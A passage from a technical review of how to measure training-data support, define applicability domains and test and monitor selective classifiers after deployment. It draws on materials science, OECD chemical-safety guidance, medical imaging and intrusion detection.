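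Schumacher and colleagues also used cross-validation to fit two curves, one predicting the error from the index and the other from the count. They compared the predicted errors with the true ones. The index explained 57% of the variation in error for random sites and 40% for clustered sites, while the count explained 74% and 71%. In some parts of the clustered map, however, the curve based on the count greatly overestimated the error.

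The real example was a map of plant species numbers in South America, based on 703 training sites. The model used four climate variables and elevation, and it explained 53% of the variation in species numbers in cross-validation. The count of similar training sites ranged from 0 to 163 and averaged 50. Parts of Patagonia and the Andes had a high index and a low count, so both measures indicated that predictions there were less reliable. In the western Amazon, the index and the count were both low, so predictions there depend on a few similar sites. The low count suggests larger errors in the Amazon, but the example cannot confirm this because nobody knows the true species numbers across the region.

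### What the reviewers questioned

The journal published the reviews of the preprint, *Estimation of local training data point densities to support the assessment* (2024), along with the replies. One of the three referees recommended publication after the correction of two typing errors. Another asked how the count of nearby training points improves a random forest and whether it works for small areas. Schumacher and colleagues replied that it plays no part in training and does not make the model more accurate. The count measures similarity between conditions, so the size of the area does not matter, and their software includes an example from a single farm.

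The same referee wanted a comparison with Kriging. Kriging would be a natural benchmark because its variance measures data support. Schumacher and colleagues answered that the two approaches rely on different assumptions, and they added a discussion of the similarities instead of a numerical test.

The third referee asked about other learning algorithms, accidental correlations and the narrow range of simulations. According to the reply on algorithms, the counts are identical for any model that uses the same folds and variable weights. A support vector machine with its own weights gave a pattern similar to the random forest's.

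Schumacher and colleagues argued that staying close to the training data matters even more when a model relies on a variable with no causal connection to the outcome. That is true, but the count cannot detect such reliance. They left simulations with other kinds of response to future work, so the numerical comparison between the index and the count still comes from one artificial quantity and two sets of sites.

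### Density of training data in materials science

Researchers use models to predict the properties of materials that nobody has made or measured. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, measure data support with a kernel density estimate. They convert it into a dissimilarity score:

d = 1 − (density at the new material) / (highest density at any training material)

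Their kernel, the bump placed on each training point, is exactly zero beyond a fixed distance, so the score is 1 for any material with no training data within that distance. In the running example, the score would be close to 0 at B and exactly 1 at C and D.

To test a cutoff on d, one has to know which predictions really are "in domain", and there is no agreed definition. Schultz and colleagues use four:

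- **Chemistry:** the material belongs to a group that experts consider similar to the training materials.
- **Single errors:** the prediction's error is smaller than the average error from always guessing the mean of the property.
- **Group errors:** the root-mean-square error of a group of predictions with similar d is smaller than the property's standard deviation.
- **Uncertainty:** the error bars in such a group match the actual errors better than those of a simple baseline, which always predicts the mean and uses the property's standard deviation as its error bar.

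For the last definition, they divide each error by the model's predicted standard deviation. If the error bars are right, these ratios follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They measure the quality of the error bars by the area between the cumulative curve of the ratios and that of this Gaussian.

The researchers used random forests, as well as ensembles of neural networks, support vector machines and linear regressions. Of the five datasets, one was artificial and the others covered the diffusion of impurities in metals, the embrittlement of steel by radiation, the strength of steel alloys and the temperatures at which materials become superconducting. The researchers held out random folds for testing, and also held out whole clusters of similar materials to create unfamiliar test data.

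Errors grew and error bars became less reliable as the density of training data fell. The table shows the share of groups in domain for random forests under the last two definitions.

| Dataset | Error better than baseline | Error bars better than baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 53% | 18% |
| Radiation damage | 64% | 43% |
| Steel strength | 47% | 33% |
| Superconductors | 45% | 27% |
| Artificial | 67% | 29% |

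On every dataset, fewer groups had acceptable error bars than acceptable predictions. For diffusion, the best cutoff on d was close to 1 for group errors but only 0.46 for error bars. A user who needs a trustworthy error bar as well as a reasonable prediction should therefore stay closer to the training data.

### How well the density cutoff worked

Schultz and colleagues chose each cutoff to maximise F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted predictions that are in domain) and recall (the share of in-domain predictions that the system accepts). For group errors, F1 was a perfect 1.00 in 16 of the 20 combinations of dataset and model. But they chose and scored the cutoff on the same groups, which they acknowledge can lead to overfitting.

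For single errors, F1 was above 0.7 in 18 of the 20 combinations, but F1 can be high even when the cutoff is not useful. In seven combinations, recall was 1.00 and precision equalled the share of all predictions that were in domain, so the cutoff rejected almost nothing. For random forests on the radiation data, accepting every prediction gives an F1 of 0.85, because 74% are in domain. The density was still informative, since ranking predictions by d beat the baseline in all 20 combinations. A designer who wants protection from large errors should set a minimum precision instead of maximising F1.

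On the diffusion data, the cutoff that maximised F1 for the chemical definition accepted 80% of the suitable materials, but only 64% of the accepted materials were suitable. Raising precision from 64% to 95% lowered recall from 80% to 20%. The density also ranked lanthanides closer to the training data than expected, although experts had classed this group of metals as unlike the training materials.

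Beating a guess of the mean is also a low standard. When Schultz and colleagues cut the permitted error for random forests on the artificial data to a quarter of its original value, precision rose from 93% to 97% and recall fell from 86% to 73%. At a hundredth of the original value, precision dropped to 19%. Density can help exclude poor predictions but not identify extremely accurate ones.

They also identified four situations in which the method can fail:

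- **The model has learned nothing.** When they shuffled the property values, every group was out of domain, so no cutoff could separate good predictions from bad ones.
- **The error bars are wrong everywhere.** Without calibration, no group met the standard for uncertainty.
- **The data do not form distinct clusters.** Holding out a cluster then produces test materials much like the training materials, so the designer cannot learn where predictions begin to fail.
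- **There are too many features.** On the diffusion data, F1 was about 0.09 higher with 25 or 50 features than with larger sets of up to 1,000.

The first three are mainly failures of the model or the test data. The fourth would be a failure of density estimation, and Schultz and colleagues recommend using no more than about 50 features.

Jacobs, Schultz and colleagues (2024) write in *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* that materials models rarely include both reliable error bars and a check on whether a material falls within the model's domain. They released random forests with both for 33 properties, and used some of them to search for new fuel-cell catalysts.

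### The domain requirement for chemical safety models

Regulators can use quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) models to predict a chemical's toxicity or other properties from its structure when test results are missing. In 2004, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five principles for judging these models. One requires "a defined domain of applicability". The others require a clearly defined property, an unambiguous algorithm, suitable measures of performance and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism.

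The OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2007) illustrates the domain with a series of alcohols. A simple model, trained on data for ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol, predicts their narcotic effect from their molecular weight. Pentanol is in the domain because its weight lies between those of butanol and hexanol. Methanol is lighter than all the training examples and octanol is heavier, so both are outside.

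The flipped rule also has a real counterpart in chemistry. For aldehydes with up to about ten carbon atoms, toxicity correlates with how readily the substance dissolves in an oily solvent rather than in water. Longer aldehydes act by a different mechanism, and the relationship no longer holds. A model trained only on the shorter ones can't learn this from its data.

The guidance warns that predictions inside the domain can also be wrong. Many esters have a narcotic effect on aquatic animals, and adding a halogen such as chlorine to a simple carbon chain does not change how the chain acts. But a halogen at one particular position in an ester makes the molecule chemically reactive and much more toxic. A model's training data may include esters and halogenated chains but no molecules that combine them in this way. Conversely, a model based on a known mechanism can be reliable beyond the range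 of its training data.

A narrower applicability domain makes predictions more reliable but leaves more chemicals without a prediction, which is the same trade-off as between selective risk and coverage. The OECD lets users and regulators decide how narrow the domain should be and does not prescribe a measure of distance or density.

The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) introduced four principles for assessing individual predictions, because even a valid model can produce an unacceptable one. The input must be correct, the substance must be within the model's domain, the prediction must be reliable and the result must suit the regulatory purpose. The second edition (2024), which is the current guidance, adds a standard format for reporting results that combine several predictions. ECHA, the European Union's chemicals agency, helped to write the framework and says it reflects ten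 years of checking such predictions under EU law.

Under the 2023 edition, regulators should disregard a prediction for a substance clearly outside the domain unless they have a good reason to use it, for example if they need a number and no laboratory test is technically possible. Near the edge of the domain, the decision depends on a separate assessment of reliability. Inside it, regulators should treat a prediction as less reliable if the training data are sparse around the substance.

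A substance may fall outside a model's domain only because nobody had tested similar chemicals when the developers built the model. If later tests show that the model is accurate for similar chemicals, regulators can give more weight to its prediction for the substance.

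## Testing a trusted region and monitoring it in use

Cross-validation error and certified selective risk are averages over inputs like those already collected. Before release, a designer can run four tests on inputs where these averages are least informative. After release, the designer has to watch for changes that the tests didn't cover.

Whoever tests a trusted region should fix all thresholds before testing. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) sets its thresholds on one part of the data and applies them once to an untouched part. Images that the system passes to a radiologist do not count as correctly classified.

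### Selective risk in bands of data support

Suppose a system accepts 1,000 labelled test inputs and gets 19 of them wrong. The error rate is 1.9% and its Clopper–Pearson upper bound is 2.8%, so the system meets a 5% limit. Sorting the same inputs by data support could give these results:

| Data support | Accepted | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 800 | 7 | 0.9% |
| Medium | 150 | 2 | 1.3% |
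| Sparse | 50 | 10 | 20% |

The system passes if every band meets the limit, and here it fails in the sparse band. With three bands and the Bonferroni correction, certifying a 5% limit takes at least 80 accepted examples per band, even if all of them are classified correctly. The sparse band has fewer than 80, so it would fail even without errors. The designer can label more examples from that band or refer every input in it.

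### Removing a group from training

A designer can create unfamiliar inputs by removing a group from the training data, retraining the model and testing it on that group. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues give the example of an intrusion detector trained on normal traffic and three kinds of attack, then tested on a fourth. The detector only has to separate attacks from normal traffic, so it can pass by referring the new attacks or by recognising them as attacks. If the removed group is an entire class, the retrained model cannot predict that class, so every accepted prediction is wrong and the system passes only if it refers nearly the whole group.

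*A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* describes a test on breast cancer data in which the model learned only four of five subtypes. The mean entropy of its predictions was 0.133 on those four and 0.271 on the fifth. Although the entropy doubled, a prediction with an entropy of 0.271 still has more than 90% confidence in one class, so a confidence threshold of 0.9 would accept it. A difference in mean entropy therefore doesn't show that the system rejects the subtype it hasn't learned, and the designer has to count how many inputs of that subtype it accepts.

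The test also covers only groups of data that the designer already has. In the running example, she could remove the 16% of training points above a height of 1. The straight and flipped rules agree on nearly all of those points, so the result would not help her decide whether to trust the prediction at C.

### Near and far shifts

Xue, Chung and colleagues, in *A unified uncertainty-informed approach for risk management of deep learning models*, evaluate uncertainty on unchanged data, shifted data and foreign inputs, and expect it to rise with each step. A trusted region passes such a test if coverage falls as the shift grows and selective risk stays within its limit. It fails if coverage holds steady while the error rate climbs, as happened with the cloudy satellite images. A region that passes on far shifts may still fail on near ones, where the second scores tested by Li and colleagues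 hardly helped.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compared classifiers with an ideal system that accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. The classifiers fell further short of this ideal as CIFAR-10 images were corrupted more heavily, and also when they were given tissue images from a different hospital system. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that selective prediction needs a better ranking of inputs or a separate check for distribution shift.

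How a designer defines a shift to harder cases can decide a test's result. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set thresholds on easy cases to limit error to 10%, then applied them to hard ones. When the model's own uncertainty score defined which cases were hard, the system referred all of them, a result the definition almost guaranteed. When another model's score defined difficulty, the system accepted some hard cases and got 23.3% of the accepted ones wrong. A threshold set on hard cases was safe but referred nearly all the easy ones.

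### Foreign inputs at the same distance

Foreign inputs are usually farther from the training data than familiar ones, so a system can pass the tests above by using distance alone. Matching foreign and familiar inputs by distance, as in the wine experiment, prevents this.

The system passes if it refers the matched foreign inputs more often than the familiar ones, or if it classifies both groups equally well. It fails if it accepts both groups equally often but makes more errors on the foreign inputs. The designer then needs either a signal other than distance, such as disagreement within an ensemble, or labelled examples from the foreign source.

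An adversary can choose inputs that have a large margin and lie close to training examples. Khokhar and colleagues do not consider any defence against adversarial attacks proven in use.

### How shift voids a threshold

A certificate does not cover inputs from a new source. In the running example, the threshold of 0.98 gave a selective risk of 0.9%. Suppose a tenth of accepted inputs now come from above height 6, with the same spread of margins as before, and that the flipped rule is true. The system gets 99.1% of those inputs wrong, which raises selective risk to 10.7% without changing coverage.

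In practice, coverage often falls too, but not by enough to maintain accuracy. Sourav, Miti and Mony (2026), in *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*, trained a system to sort photographs of the eye into nine diagnoses. They set a threshold for 95% accuracy among accepted images and kept it fixed. The system accepted 88% of images from the original source and classified 94.7% of those correctly. On two outside datasets, it accepted 67% and 59% of images, with accuracies of 85.0% and 66.5% on those it accepted. A separate threshold, chosen to rule out glaucoma in 90% of eyes without the disease, did so for only 26.4% of such eyes in another outside dataset.

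Including some shifted data in the calibration set can help. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that choose from a fixed list of options. It certified thresholds for a 10% error limit on familiar data and two practice shifts, then ran 27 tests on other shifts. Depending on the model, the error rate exceeded the limit in 3 to 5 tests with a learned uncertainty score and in 5 to 15 with the highest class probability. The certificates had 90% confidence, so up to about three failures in 27 would be unsurprising even without any shift.

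Saeed and colleagues left distance from familiar inputs out of their score. A model fitted on two practice shifts learns that predictions on distant inputs are usually wrong, but this held for only some later shifts. Some unfamiliar tasks were easy, and the classifier gave confident wrong answers to some questions that resembled familiar ones.

Whether a designer can repair a threshold depends on what has changed. Priye and colleagues tested requests to a digital assistant, some of which were outside its scope. When the share of out-of-scope requests rose from about 6% in the original data to 30%, the precision of the old rule fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the calibration data to match the new proportions restored precision to 93.5% but reduced coverage to 45.5%.

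Reweighting works only where the calibration data cover the new inputs. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) assumes a limit on how many times more common any kind of input can be in use than in the calibration data. The calibration source almost never produces a point at C, so no practical limit would hold there.

Reweighting also fails when the inputs stay the same but their correct labels change. Priye and colleagues found that recalibrating with new labels could restore precision after a small change, but coverage fell by about half. After a change twice as large, the recalibrated system accepted nothing.

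### Monitoring without labels

Once a system is in use, labels often arrive late or never, but a designer can count low-support inputs without them. Suppose such inputs normally make up 2% of traffic. A batch of 1,000 should contain about 20, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.4. A count of 40 is about 4.5 standard deviations above that average. If the inputs are independent, chance alone would produce a count of at least 40 in only about 4 of every 100,000 batches.

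Average confidence is a much less reliable signal. Ahmed, Rahaman and colleagues (2026), in *The dashboard says “perfect”*, trained intrusion detectors on network traffic from 2017 and tested them on traffic from 2018, then did the reverse. A common method for estimating accuracy from confidence predicted 100% accuracy for a model that had correctly identified no attacks. This model also had the highest agreement with other models.

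Conformal prediction sets that should have contained the correct label 90% of the time did so as little as 1.6% of the time for some classes. But of the statistics that don't require labels, only the share of inputs on which the conformal system abstained gave a correct warning in all 12 trials.

A change in class proportions may leave both confidence and data support the same. Saeed and colleagues therefore compared how often each label was predicted in each window of 50 inputs with its usual frequency. This test detected 95% to 99% of the changes in class proportions that detectors based on confidence or distance missed. They used simulation to set each alarm to go off in at most 5% of streams without a shift.

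A change in the inputs can trigger an alarm even when predictions have not become worse. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises shift detectors for this and instead tracks disagreement between models. The intrusion results show that this approach can miss failures when the models fail in the same way, because they still agree.

### Auditing accepted predictions

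People's labels for referred cases provide no direct evidence about the predictions the system accepted. A confident error on a well-supported input doesn't increase the number of referrals or low-support inputs. To find such errors, someone has to check a sample of accepted cases.

Suppose again that a pocket contains 1% of accepted predictions and all of them are wrong. A random audit needs 299 cases for a 95% chance of including at least one from the pocket. If the pocket lies in a low-support band that holds 2% of accepted predictions, checking five random cases from that band gives a 97% chance. Part of the audit should therefore sample accepted inputs with low support. The rest should be a random sample of all accepted predictions, because pockets can also occur where support is high. When estimating the overall error rate, the auditor has to give the extra low-support cases less weight.

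*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) treats monitoring as a statistical test that raises an alarm when the running error rate is too far above its normal level, with a fixed limit on the chance of a false alarm. Such tests can be slow. When Priye and colleagues changed the correct labels for 2.5% of inputs, their monitor detected the change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

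### SPROUT, a monitor with several measures

*Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) describes SPROUT, a monitor for classifiers whose internal workings the user cannot see. SPROUT uses nine types of uncertainty measure, including softmax confidence, entropy, agreement with other classifiers and how well a small network can reconstruct the input. A second classifier combines the results and decides whether to reject the prediction. It learns from errors on other datasets, so a user can apply it to a new task without retraining it.

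SPROUT's best result was with a logistic regression that misclassified 22.63% of network traffic inputs. SPROUT rejected 22.64% of all predictions, including every error, so only about 0.01% of predictions were correct but rejected. With an image classifier for photographs of food, SPROUT caught about 80% of errors, reducing the errors that were still accepted from 16.7% of all inputs to 3.3%.

Other results were weaker. For one neural network on a different network-traffic dataset, SPROUT rejected about as many predictions as the network got wrong, but it missed many of the errors, so a large share of the predictions it rejected were correct. On photographs of flowers and facial expressions, it removed few errors. It also made classification four to five times slower.

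For supervised classifiers on tabular data, agreement with other classifiers accounted for 87% of the total feature importance in the second classifier, while the two measures of how unusual an input is accounted for only 5%. But the training and test inputs for each task came from the same dataset, so the experiment was unlikely to show much benefit from measuring how unusual an input is.

### Comparing whole batches

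SafeML judges recent inputs in batches rather than one at a time. Once a batch is large enough, SafeML measures the distance between the batch's distribution and that of the training data. In *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (2023), Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues found that a simulated driving example needed 140 inputs per batch, compared with 120 under an earlier method that made stronger assumptions.

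The original SafeML gives a yes-or-no decision on whether to trust the model on a batch. Farhad and colleagues replace this with an expected error rate. They create calibration batches with growing shares of unfamiliar inputs by corrupting images or leaving a class out of training, and fit a curve that predicts the error rate from the distance. A designer can choose a different acceptance threshold for each setting, such as a stricter one for detecting pedestrians near a school.

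A batch monitor can miss a change that affects few inputs. One of SafeML's distances is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With a batch of 1,000 and a much larger training set, the gap must exceed about 0.043 to be significant at the 5% level. If the share of inputs far above the training data rises from 2% to 4%, the gap grows by only about 0.02. The test would usually miss this change, although a count of low-support inputs detects it easily. A batch test is better suited to a small change in every input, such as a camera making all its pictures slightly darker, but it cannot identify which inputs to refer.

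### What referral needs from people

Referral works only if someone has time to review the cases. In the study of eye photographs, the share of images referred rose from 12% to 33% on one outside dataset and 41% on another. At those rates, a clinic that takes 1,000 images a day and planned for 120 referrals would receive 330 or 410. The designer needs to decide in advance what happens when reviewers cannot keep up, because lowering the threshold to clear the queue would remove the protection when the inputs have changed.

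Too many warnings can also make people ignore them. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes a sepsis model used in hundreds of US hospitals. In a validation at one large academic centre, the model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalisations but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. The article also warns of automation bias, where clinicians follow an algorithm even though their own judgement would have been correct. To guard against this, reviewers can record their own answer before they see the classifier's.

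Most studies of selective prediction measure only accuracy on accepted cases, so they do not show how well the combined system of classifier and human reviewer works. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* calls for a study of how doctors act on the cases a system refers to them.

### Monitoring the operating domain

Engineers of automated vehicles define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. As Khokhar and colleagues summarise it, the industry white paper *Safety First for Automated Driving* divides a classifier into input processing, the neural network, uncertainty estimation and output processing, and calls for continuous monitoring of all four. The input checks include detecting out-of-distribution inputs. A technical report on trustworthy AI from the standards bodies ISO and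 IEC also calls for diagnostic measures that bring a system to a safe state when it behaves abnormally.

The safe state depends on the machine. A car can brake when it does not recognise an obstacle, but an aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its system needs a way to keep flying safely.

Automotive engineers also analyse the "safety of the intended functionality", which covers hazards that arise without any component failing, such as a sensor performing poorly in rain. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) applies this to object detection with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. It tests whether a threshold set in one condition still meets its error limit in another. A separate threshold for each condition helps little when a condition has few examples.

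A vehicle's written operating domain may include both rain and darkness even though its training data contain hardly any rainy nights. Defining the domain therefore doesn't replace measuring how well the training data cover it.

### Matching symptoms to faults

An uncertainty signal can stop being useful even when the classifier still works to some extent. *Uncertainty-Aware Single-Channel Surface EMG Classification for Low-Resource Hand Gesture Recognition* tested a model that recognises hand gestures from muscle signals on 40 people recorded with different equipment. The model's accuracy was better than chance, but its uncertainty was close to the maximum for everyone and was almost uncorrelated with how well it did on each person. Setting aside the more uncertain half of the predictions raised accuracy by only 2.6 percentage points.

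The table lists this and other symptoms with their likely causes.

| Symptom | Likely fault | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals rise and support falls | A new kind of input has appeared | Label a sample of the new inputs |
| Referrals rise but support is steady | More cases are ambiguous, or measurements are noisier | Check the sensors and the mix of cases |
| Errors cluster at large margins | The boundary is wrong in a sparse region, or a subgroup is missing from the training data | Audit accepted cases by band of support |
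| Support no longer predicts error | The features hide the relevant difference, or nearly all inputs have moved away from the training data | Compare distances in several feature spaces |
| Predicted classes change but confidence does not | Class proportions have changed, or the model favours one class | Label a sample from each predicted class |
| Audited errors rise but the inputs look the same | The correct labels for the same inputs have changed | Collect new labels and retrain |
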